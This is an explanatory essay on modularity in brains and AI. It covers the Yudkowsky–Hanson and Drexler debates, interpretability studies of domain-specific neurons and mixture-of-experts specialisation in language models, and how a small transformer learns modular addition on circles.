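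Critics of the hypothesis ask why vision, hearing and language occupy much the same places in everyone's brain if any region could have learned any of them. Defenders reply that this is mostly because of where signals arrive. The visual region, they say, learns to see because it receives signals from the eyes. The ferret experiments support this reply, because a region's work changed when its input did.

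Another objection is that the rewired ferrets still had their ordinary visual regions, and their brains might have learned to send signals there. Defenders answer that researchers put electrodes into the rewired region itself and found that it responded to what the animals saw.

Two other objections to the idea of a universal learner are harder to answer. The first is that some people who lose the ability to recognise faces never get it back, although a universal learner should be able to use another region for the task. Defenders point out that many stroke patients recover lost abilities with retraining, but that doesn't explain why others don't. The second is that the young of many mammals can do complicated things soon after birth, before they have had time to learn much.

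The ferret experiment shows that regions for hearing and vision start out similar enough for one to take over much of the other's work. This is strong evidence against the idea that each has its own elaborate circuit from birth. The experiment provides much less evidence about older parts of the brain. Even under the hypothesis, those parts have fixed jobs, such as evaluating rewards and choosing which regions should pass signals to which others. By most definitions these parts would be built-in modules, even though none is a module for faces or grammar.

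### The Bitter Lesson and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known argument in AI against building in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward. Goldfeder and colleagues summarise the lesson as that approaches that scale with computing power tend to outperform those that rely on domain knowledge. A researcher who spends years building expert knowledge into a program is likely to get worse results than one who uses a simpler method and waits for more powerful computers.

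Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but still argue for specialisation. They distinguish between how much engineers know about a task and how narrowly the system focuses on it, which people on both sides tend to overlook. As computing power grows, engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system may still do better if it works only on proteins. Sutton's observation is about what people put into a system, so it counts against hand-made modules but not against specialised parts that a network forms on its own.

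AlphaGo Zero, the program Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about in 2017, looked like a pure example of the lesson. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions, while AlphaGo Zero had a single network. It used no hand-made features and no records of human games. After three days of self-play it was better than any human player, and it went on to become the strongest version of AlphaGo yet.

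Yudkowsky contrasted this with Hanson's view. As he understood it, Hanson believed that progress comes mainly from accumulated knowledge of particular domains and from special-purpose components that many companies develop and sell to each other, and that architecture, the overall design of a system, matters less. But AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better than earlier versions. One laboratory built it with a simpler design and did not need to buy components from many other companies. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI.

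Hanson answered that computer science had long offered simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Sorting algorithms order lists better than any clerk, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, often predicts better than an expert. Together, these tools had not produced anything close to human breadth, and he saw no reason to think that AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed. He expected a broad system to need a lot of detail whatever its architecture, because most of the difficulty in software comes from managing combinations of tools.

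Readers objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced several existing tools rather than adding another. It was simpler than the earlier version, and similar learning methods had already worked for recognising images and playing video games. This is a good reply to the claim that one more tool proves nothing, but it does not show that a single tool could do everything.

The two men also counted different things as the system, which affected how general AlphaGo Zero seemed. Its learning algorithm could have learned chess instead, with new rules and another round of training, but the network it produced could play only Go.

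### What would have changed their minds

Hanson said that the best evidence on whether broad ability requires complexity is how complex broadly able systems are. The human brain was the only example he had, and he expected artificial systems to provide more evidence once they existed. A reader who found his view more convincing than Yudkowsky's said he would shift his view if scientists came to agree that the brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems gained ability over a long period without becoming more complex.

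There is still no such consensus about the brain. Results on the other test since 2017 have favoured Yudkowsky's side. A transformer repeats the same two kinds of layer, and for years developers improved language models mainly by adding layers, widening them and training on more text. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) cites a rise in accuracy at adding three-digit numbers from 1 to 80 per cent as models grew from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters. Engineers had not given the larger model any part for arithmetic that the smaller one lacked.

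Whether this counts as gaining ability without gaining complexity depends on whether we consider the design or the weights. The design stayed simple, but the larger model had 169 billion more weights, and a full account of what they do might be very complicated. Hanson could say that the weights contain all the detail he predicted. If so, he was still wrong that programmers would have to supply it, since most of it came from training and very little from them.

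Yudkowsky thought Hanson's side would now need to believe that the real world, unlike Go, is full of hard-to-learn facts that people gathered over centuries and that AI systems can't absorb quickly. As a test, he wanted someone to write this down and watch for evidence against it. Language models have provided a lot of that evidence, because in a single training run a model takes in a large share of what people have written about medicine, law and programming.

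AlphaGo Zero did better without human knowledge, but a language model depends on text written by people, so the accumulated knowledge that Hanson stressed turned out to be very important. The companies that sell these models also connect them to search engines, calculators and other programs, much like Hanson's combinations of tools. Yudkowsky's side has done better on how much people need to design, and Hanson's on how much a system depends on what people have already learned.

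Some participants also named results that would count against Yudkowsky's position. One would have doubted runaway growth in ability if researchers had worked hard on networks that rewrite their own weights and architecture but had seen little improvement. That result would test self-improvement, which could succeed or fail whether or not a system has modules.

### A collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler starts with what a user wants done and describes general intelligence as a comprehensive range of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. Narrower services can combine to provide broader ones, and some services exist only to coordinate others. The range can keep growing because developing new services is itself one of the services. A system that develops services would have to interpret a client's request, suggest ways to meet it,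 build and test a new service, and improve it in response to feedback.

This argument supports external modules. It does not require a network to have separate parts inside, and it allows the learning algorithm to be fully general. Drexler points out that even an ideal general learner would not automatically be good at everything. It could learn any particular skill, but it would have to do so with limited time, information and resources.

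A narrow service may also need broad knowledge. Someone translating a novel may have to know some history, psychology and chemistry. A translation system could therefore learn from text on every subject and still only translate. A service can specialise in a task without specialising in a body of knowledge.

Saltzer notes that hierarchy allows delegation as well as the stability that the watchmakers illustrate. No single office could invent a different name for each of the hundreds of millions of computers on the internet, so one body hands out "edu", another hands out "mit" within it, and a department names its own machines. Similarly, a team can improve a translation service without asking the people who work on image recognition, provided the two teams have agreed on what their services pass to each other.

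That agreement may be the hard part. When Armstrong raised the problem of combining specialists, a commenter replied that computer science had already solved it with the weighted majority algorithm. The algorithm takes predictions from several experts, gives more weight to those that have been right, and chooses the prediction with the most total weight. If the best of n experts makes m mistakes, a standard version makes at most about 2.4 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes.

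But this works only when all the experts are answering the same question. Another commenter imagined Columbus planning a voyage and deciding how much time to spend charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. An expert on each task could answer questions about it, but none could tell him how to divide his time. Something has to understand enough about all three tasks to weigh them against each other. Drexler would give that job to a coordinating service, but the service would need some of the generality that the specialists were supposed to make unnecessary.

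### Specialists and archipelagos in 2026

Two position papers from 2026 argue for specialisation on the ground that people are less general than they think.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, say that people are good at what mattered for survival and can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best chess player in history, but ordinary computer programs easily beat him. The paper therefore recommends replacing the goal of general intelligence with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which could learn to outperform people at anything they can do and learn useful tasks that they can't. This intelligence is measured by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

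Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had already objected to this view of people in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. A general one only has to be able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and Hassabis and Musk think brains can do this. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

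The reply is true of every physical system, specialised or not, so it shows only that nothing is general in the strictest sense. A system that performs well across many unrelated tasks could still be possible and worth building.

Goldfeder and colleagues insist on specialisation but leave open whether it is inside one system or spread across several. They allow that one system might match the specialists if it recovers specialisation internally, for instance by routing different tasks to different parameters. Their argument is therefore weaker than the paper's slogan, that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry, because a single system could acceptably do both if it had different parts for each.

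Kilov was responding to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who had argued in 2025 that real intelligence does more with less, as when a physicist uses one idea, the inverse square law, to understand gravity, electric charge and sound. In their view, a collection of separate abilities, however large, would not be real intelligence.

Kilov replies that by this standard most human thinking would not qualify either. In one experiment, people read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and attacking from several sides at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Sending weak rays from several directions solves the problem in the same way, but only 3 of 15 people thought of this when they weren't told that the story might help.

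Experts often do badly just outside their field. Neurologists are poor at diagnosing heart patients, and radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the better players had more trouble adapting. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a huge store of specialised patterns. He also concludes that an "archipelago of experts", millions of narrow modules with little in common, should count as general intelligence too, and he thinks current language models already resemble one.

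The tumour experiments don't entirely support him. When the researchers told people to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76 per cent found a complete or partial solution in another. They could apply the idea but hadn't noticed it was relevant until they were told. If their knowledge were held in islands with nothing to connect them, the hint would not have helped.

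An archipelago of specialised modules also has trouble with new tasks, because however many modules it has, someone can ask for a task that none of them covers. Krakauer and colleagues pointed out that a person can often start on an unfamiliar task after a few minutes of instruction, while other primates need long training by trial and error. Drexler's collection of services can meet such requests because it includes a service that builds new ones. Kilov's archipelago would need something similar, and that builder would be more general than any module it built.

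### Built in, learned or added on

Tooby and Cosmides mean modules that evolution builds into the brain. Kilov's evidence concerns modules that people learn, such as routines for bridge or radiology. Hanson means components that people make and accumulate, and Drexler means separate services. Armstrong's model works the same way wherever a system's abilities come from.

Many of these views are compatible. Someone could agree with Sutton that engineers should build in very little, with Kilov that skill is a store of narrow patterns, and with Drexler that separate systems should do separate jobs. But Tooby and Cosmides directly disagree with supporters of the universal learning hypothesis about how much evolution has to supply to brains before learning begins. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement about how much people have to supply to machines.

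The need for specialised modules could differ between brains and AI systems. Predispositions help a learner most when it has little experience, because they rule out possibilities it would otherwise have to test. A newborn foal has to stand within hours, and a child learns to talk from a few years of conversation. Developers can give a language model far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Natural selection may therefore have favoured built-in modules for abilities that an AI system can learn through training.

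## Specialised parts in trained networks

All the layers of a transformer have the same design, and their weights start as random numbers. If the trained network has one part for grammar and another for arithmetic, training must have produced them.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues looked for specialised parts in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They chose 46 tasks from four domains that seem to rely on different networks of regions in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning, which covered arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short programs. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as judging whether an iron chain dropped into a swimming pool will float. The other nine tested social reasoning, such as inferring how someone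 feels after losing a competition.

If training produces a part for each domain, two arithmetic tasks should depend on many of the same neurons, while an arithmetic task and a task about feelings should have few in common.

### Attribution patching

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. To find out whether a neuron matters for a task, we can change its activation and see whether the model's answer changes. Han and colleagues studied MLP neurons, and two of their models have about 1.77 million of them. Testing each neuron separately would take that many forward passes for a single problem. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron from two forward passes and one backward pass.

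The method needs each problem in two versions that are nearly identical but have different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers run the model on both versions and record every neuron's activation. They also measure the model's preference, meaning how much higher it scores "are" than "is". The backward pass then gives a gradient for each neuron, which is how fast the preference rises as that neuron's activation rises. The neuron's attribution score is

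(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

Neuron B distinguishes plural from singular most sharply, but it has little effect on the choice of verb. Neuron C strongly influences the verb but responds almost identically to singular and plural. Neuron A both distinguishes the two and influences the verb, so it gets the highest score.

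The score is an estimate based on the assumption that the preference changes linearly with the activation. If the preference rises steeply and then levels off, the estimate will be wrong, so Han and colleagues checked their results by ablation.

### Four domains in six models

For each task, the researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the examples and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent for two from different domains.

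If each set has 2,000 neurons, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means the tasks share about 457 neurons, and 3.0 per cent means they share about 117. Two sets picked at random from two million neurons would share about two. So tasks from different domains share many fewer neurons than tasks from the same domain, but far more than they would by chance.

Han and colleagues also had a clustering program sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. The groups largely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

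For the ablation experiments, they took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on a different task. In those neurons only, they substituted the activations from the alternative version of the problem. If the neurons found for addition also matter for logic puzzles, the model should start to answer the wrong puzzle. This is how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost:

| Source of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
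|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Formal reasoning has a large influence on the bottom row because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 possible pairings of tasks from the same domain. Many of its tasks are also closely related, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. If all four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points.

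The result for social reasoning is much weaker than the others. The models may have a part for social reasoning, but this experiment is not good evidence for one. When the researchers shuffled the domain labels at random, 7.4 per cent of the shuffles gave a difference at least as large as the one between 7.9 and 2.0, so that difference could easily be luck. Disabling neurons from the other three domains also lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as disabling the social neurons did.

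The size of the losses depends on the ablation method. Substituting activations from the alternative problem causes larger losses, because it gives the model misleading information as well as removing the right information. In one model, ablating formal-reasoning neurons this way lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Replacing the activations with their average values lowered scores by 8.0 points, and setting them to zero lowered scores by 6.2. With all three methods, the loss was still several times larger within the domain than outside it.

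The researchers also asked this model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. When they switched off its main language neurons, it got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they switched off its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences that were wrong about rubber bands. This is a double dissociation, although a single example is weak evidence.

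Han and colleagues tested whether the clusters come from vocabulary. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings, so a network might group them by their words without doing any reasoning. The researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that can handle the language tasks but not the reasoning. It got both versions of a reasoning problem right only 3 to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, because it usually gave the same answer to both. In GPT-2 the overlaps separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. Grouping the tasks by similarity of wording scored at most 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping them by neurons.

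The vocabulary explanation therefore looks wrong, or at least incomplete. But even the smallest of the six models is nearly 200 times larger than GPT-2, so we can't tell from this control whether the finer divisions come with the ability to reason or simply with size.

### How much the parts share

The separation between domains is clearest among the most important neurons. If we count the top 5 per cent for each task instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the overlap is 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. The gap has to narrow somewhat, because larger sets drawn from the same pool overlap more. But ablation shows the same trend. In the one model where the researchers tried it, removing the top 5 per cent lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and almost 17 points outside it. Besides the specialised neurons, the networks seem to contain a good deal of machinery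 that many tasks use.

An earlier study, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), found clear specialisation for language but little for reasoning or social inference. Using a method from brain imaging, the researchers showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then picked out the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words. Setting these units to zero ruined the language of all ten models they tested this way. Given "The quick brown fox", one model repeated "fool" over and over, but it could still finish the phrase when the same number of random units were zeroed instead. The researchers used similar contrasts to look for units for reasoning and social inference, but zeroing those units revealed specialisation for reasoning in only three models and for social inference in only four.

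These models had at most 13 billion parameters, making them smaller than the ones Han and colleagues used. AlKhamissi and colleagues also studied entries in the running lists that all layers read and update, whereas Han and colleagues studied neurons inside the layers. Either difference could explain why one group found parts for reasoning more consistently than the other.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt even the result for language. A few neurons in these networks have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A method that looks for big differences in activation is likely to pick these neurons, and disturbing them can damage everything a model does. The ruined sentences might therefore come from general damage and be weak evidence for a language part.

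Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. To test one, they feed the model a problem but give every connection outside the circuit the values it would have on a different problem. They then compute

faithfulness = (circuit's score − misled score) / (full model's score − misled score)

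where the misled score is what the model gets when every connection carries values from the different problem. If the full model scores 0.9, the misled model −0.7 and the circuit 0.7, faithfulness is 1.4/1.6, or about 0.88. Hanna and colleagues accepted a circuit once it reached 0.85. The ablations described so far show whether neurons are necessary for a task, while this test shows whether a circuit is sufficient for it.

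They found circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as plurals and verb agreement. The other five used language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which box holds the apple. The median overlap between circuits was 15 per cent for pairs of form tasks, 11 per cent for pairs of the other tasks, and 11 per cent for mixed pairs. This does not match the single language network described in brain studies. Yet circuits from each group performed other tasks in their own group better than tasks in the other group. Perhaps related circuits share a few connections that account for most of their performance, and differ in many that matter less.

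The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Han and colleagues point out that Hanna's second group mixes several kinds of thinking, so we shouldn't expect much overlap within it. Hanna's circuits were fairly large, averaging from 0.7 to 3 per cent of a model's connections. At thresholds of 1 and 5 per cent, Han and colleagues' own gap shrinks to about the same range. Connections and neurons are not directly comparable, but both sets of results would fit a network with small specialised cores surrounded by shared parts.

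Some circuits share parts. In one of the ten tasks, the model reads that Alice and Bob went to the store and Alice gave a bottle of water to someone, and it has to supply "Bob". In another, it reads about an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, and has to give the colour of the textbook. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in 2024 that a version of GPT-2 used many of the same mechanisms for both. This makes sense, because both tasks require the model to choose one of several words it has already read and copy it. The shared parts specialise in this sub-task rather than in a subject such as names or colours.

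Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, describe an extreme case of different tasks sharing neurons. They gave models one prompt each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual work, and looked for neurons that were among the most active on all four. In one model with 8 billion parameters they found 90, or 0.0072 per cent of its neurons. Switching these off reduced the model's score to zero on all four benchmarks, while switching off 90 random neurons made hardly any difference. Replacing the 90 activations with their average values did just as much damage, so the neurons seem to carry information that changes from token to token.

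This doesn't refute Han and colleagues, because a model can have separate parts for different domains that all depend on the same neurons. But attribution patching could easily miss such neurons. It multiplies each neuron's score by the difference in its activity between two versions of a problem, so a neuron that is equally active on both scores zero, however much the model depends on it. The method is much better at finding what distinguishes one answer from another than what every answer requires, so its overlap figures may understate how much the domains share.

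Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for modules without choosing the domains in advance. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, they grouped neurons that are active on the same texts. Their method can't measure sharing either, because it assigns every neuron to exactly one module.

The parts also communicate through a shared medium, the running lists that all layers read and update, so a part for grammar needs no direct connection to a part for physics. Gurnee and colleagues took up the idea of a shared medium in July 2026, in work on a global workspace in language models. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human mind in which many specialised processes work separately, and whatever enters a common space becomes available to all of them. Because parts that share such a space can have narrow jobs without being closed off from one another,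 a transformer could have modules in Barrett and Kurzban's sense and very few in Fodor's.

### Why parts separate

Next-token prediction does not require a network to handle grammar and physics in separate parts. Researchers who evolved small networks in computer simulations have found two conditions under which separate parts appear anyway.

In 2005 the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect when exactly one of the first two inputs was on and exactly one of the last two was on. The other goal replaced "and" with "or". When the goal stayed fixed, evolution usually produced tangled circuits that worked. When the goal switched back and forth every few generations, evolution produced circuits with one part for each pair of inputs and another to combine the results. Both goals required checking each pair, so only the combining part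 had to change after each switch.

In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved modular networks without changing the goal during evolution. The networks had to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of a tiny artificial retina. When the researchers selected only for performance, most networks lacked clear modules. When they also selected for fewer connections, the networks became much more modular, often with separate parts for the two halves. The two halves could be judged independently, so connections between them counted against a network and brought little benefit.

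Training a language model somewhat resembles the changing goals, because predicting text about chemistry requires different knowledge from predicting gossip, while both require grammar. However, each training step usually averages over many documents, so the network is never trained on one subject alone for long.

Explanations based on saving resources are harder to apply. A brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy, and keeping most neurons quiet during any one task saves some of it. Han and colleagues point out that their models have no such pressure to save energy, because the loss doesn't penalise the number of active neurons. Specialised parts formed anyway, so saving energy can't be necessary for them to form. But this argument is about penalising activity, and Clune's team penalised connections. Developers often train networks with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly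 towards zero at each step and so acts as a mild penalty on connections. Han and colleagues' results don't rule out that weight decay helped the specialised parts form.

Han and colleagues favour an explanation based on interference: separate neurons limit the damage that learning one thing can do to another, and they keep signals for grammar and physics from mixing when a text needs both. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They examined finished models and did not follow the parts as they formed.

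They also suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, since brains and language models both developed it. Biologists reason this way about wings, which bats and birds evolved separately. The argument is weaker for language models because they learn from text that people wrote. If human brains divide the world into physical and social matters, human writing may well reflect that division, and a network trained to predict that writing could learn it.

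Specialised parts might not be necessary for a network to be capable, even if every capable network turned out to have them. They could be a by-product of learning many things. The ablation results show that a network does badly without certain neurons it has come to depend on, but not that it had to be organised that way.

An experiment could help show whether networks need specialised modules. Researchers would train several networks of the same size on the same data for the same time, penalising some for using separate neurons for different domains and others for sharing neurons. They would then check by ablation that the penalties had changed the networks' organisation, and compare the networks' abilities. If the networks forced to share neurons did just as well, modules would be optional. If they did worse, the penalty might simply have made training harder. Researchers would need to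 rule this out, for instance by training other networks with an equally strong penalty that didn't affect modularity. They should also repeat the experiment at several sizes, because a large network may have room for separate parts when a small one does not.

### Division by design

Engineers can also divide a network before training begins. In a mixture of experts, the experts are small MLPs that take the place of the single MLP in a layer. The layer's output is

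y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

where x is the token's running list, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i returns for it, and pᵢ is the probability the router assigns to that expert.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. For the token "of", the router produces the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. To turn these into probabilities, it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. It therefore chooses experts 1 and 2. If expert 1 returns (4, 1) and expert 2 returns (−2, 3), the output is

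0.64 × (4, 1) + 0.23 × (−2, 3) = (2.10, 1.33).

Experts 3 and 4 do not process this token. The next token may go to a different pair, and the next layer has its own router and experts.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, and eight of them are active for each token. One is always active, and the router chooses the other seven.

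The experts don't usually specialise in subjects such as law or chemistry. Wang and colleagues also trained a standard version of their model and grouped tokens by the experts that handled them. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A single chemistry document used experts throughout the network.

One reason is that the router assigns each token to experts separately. The loss does not reward it for sending consecutive words of a chemistry paper to the same experts, and a word's type may be easier to recognise than the document's subject.

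Another reason is load balancing. Without some correction, a router may send most tokens to a few favourites and leave the rest untrained. Developers therefore add a penalty to the loss:

n × Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over all experts

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and each token sent to one of them, even use gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼), or 1. Sending every token to the same expert with probability 1 gives 4.

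For convenience, developers often compute this penalty over only a few documents at a time. If those documents are all about chemistry, a chemistry expert would receive nearly every token, and the penalty would be high. An expert in prepositions wouldn't raise the penalty in this way, because every document contains prepositions in similar proportions. But balancing over more documents doesn't seem to be enough by itself to produce experts in subjects. Wang and colleagues' standard model appears to have done this too, and its experts still specialised mainly by word type.

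### Experts for subjects

EMO gets experts to specialise by subject by making all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. Wang and colleagues chose this restriction because most documents stay on one subject. EMO averages the router's probabilities over the whole document, and each token must choose from the experts with the highest averages. In the example with four experts, if the pool contained only experts 2 and 3, the token "of" could no longer use expert 1. It would go to experts 2 and 3, with their probabilities scaled up to 0.71 and 0.29 so that they add up to one.

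Nobody labels the documents or decides what the subjects are. The size of the pool varies randomly between documents so that the model doesn't learn to depend on one size. The load-balancing penalty covers many documents at once, so a chemistry paper can use a few experts heavily as long as other documents use the rest.

Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by their experts in EMO and got groups such as health, US politics, and reviews of films and music. Most tokens in a document fell into the same group.

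They then tested whether a few experts could handle a subject on their own. For each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from physics to philosophy, they kept the experts that EMO's router favoured on a small set of examples and deleted the rest. EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point with a quarter of the experts left, and by about 3 with an eighth left. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points respectively. The larger loss would take it from 42 per cent to about 27, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers.

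This is useful because a mixture of experts normally needs all its experts in memory, even though each token uses only a few. Someone who wants help only with biology could run a much smaller model.

Wang and colleagues also suggest switching off groups of experts to remove abilities, such as biomedical knowledge that someone might misuse. Their deletion test shows that the biology experts work without the others, but not that removing them would remove the ability, because the other experts might still contain a fair amount of biological knowledge. Checking this would require deleting the biology experts and testing the remaining model on biology.

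The comparison between the two models also bears on whether specialised parts are needed, because they had the same architecture and training data and differed in how they were trained to use their experts. With all experts available, they scored as follows:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice benchmarks | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five benchmarks with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
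| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as matching the standard model, which is fair, though EMO is slightly behind on four of the five rows. Dividing the experts by subject made EMO much easier to take apart but no more capable as a whole. We can't tell from this comparison how a network with no subject-level parts would perform, because the standard model may have had such parts too, spread across many experts.

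## What a network learns when it is trained on an algorithm

Ablation can show which neurons a model needs for arithmetic, but not what they compute. Researchers have worked out nearly the whole procedure that one small network uses.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, totals start again from zero at 113, as hours do at 12, so 70 + 60 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 37 comes after 36.

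To add two numbers modulo 113, a programmer would add them and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. A network trained on this task learned to treat the numbers as angles instead.

An ordinary clock face shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network doesn't store an angle directly. It stores the angle's cosine and sine, which are 0.5 and −0.866 for 10, and −0.866 and 0.5 for 5. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

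cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (0.5 × −0.866) − (−0.866 × 0.5) = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.866 × −0.866) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, which is the correct time 5 hours after 10 o'clock. The method doesn't need to subtract 12, because 450 degrees and 90 degrees are the same point on the circle.

To read off the answer, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

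cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

In the example, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. This step is easy for the network because cos c and sin c are fixed for each answer and can be stored as weights. Multiplying the cosines and sines of a and b is harder, and the attention layer and the neurons together approximate it.

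### Why one circle is not enough

With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart. If the right answer scores 1, the numbers on either side of it score 0.998, so a small error could give one of them the highest score.

The network therefore uses five circles. On one of them, each number is 14 places further round than the last, or about 45 degrees. This makes consecutive numbers easy to tell apart, but the number 8 above the right answer lands right beside it, because 8 × 14 is 112, one place short of a full turn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a circle with larger steps gives sharper peaks, but more of them.

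The other four circles move 35, 41, 42 and 52 places for each number, so their false peaks are elsewhere. The network adds the scores from all five circles. If each circle counted equally, the right answer would score 5, the numbers on either side of it about −2, and the number that is 8 too high about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. When they removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Replacing the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines cut the already tiny loss on sums outside the training set to about a fifth of its previous value. The formula is therefore a slightly cleaner version of what the network does.

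The network took time to find this procedure. It soon got every training sum right but failed on the rest, which means it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles had been forming gradually, and that accuracy jumped when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Without such a penalty, the network's accuracy on new sums never jumped.

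The network learns a procedure that is almost always right, but only on a fixed set of inputs. It has one token for each of the 113 numbers, so nobody can test it on a larger number.

### The same idea in other networks

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for modulo 113. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating model learned the same trigonometric identities from pictures of numbers.

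Multiplication modulo 113 looked different at first because the network seemed to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces that impression to the wrong method of analysis. The network turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms, and then adds on circles.

We can check the trick with 7 in place of 113. The powers of 3, modulo 7, are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. To multiply 6 by 4, we add their positions in this list, 3 and 4, to get 7. The seventh power is the same as the first, so the answer is 3. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 24 is 3 more than 21, a multiple of 7. For 113, listing the numbers in order of the powers of 3 revealed a few clear frequencies in the network.

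Still, networks trained on the same task can learn different procedures that all give the right answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes two variants, known as the clock and the pizza, and a network can contain several at once. The clock adds angles, as above. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which works because pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can change which mechanism forms.
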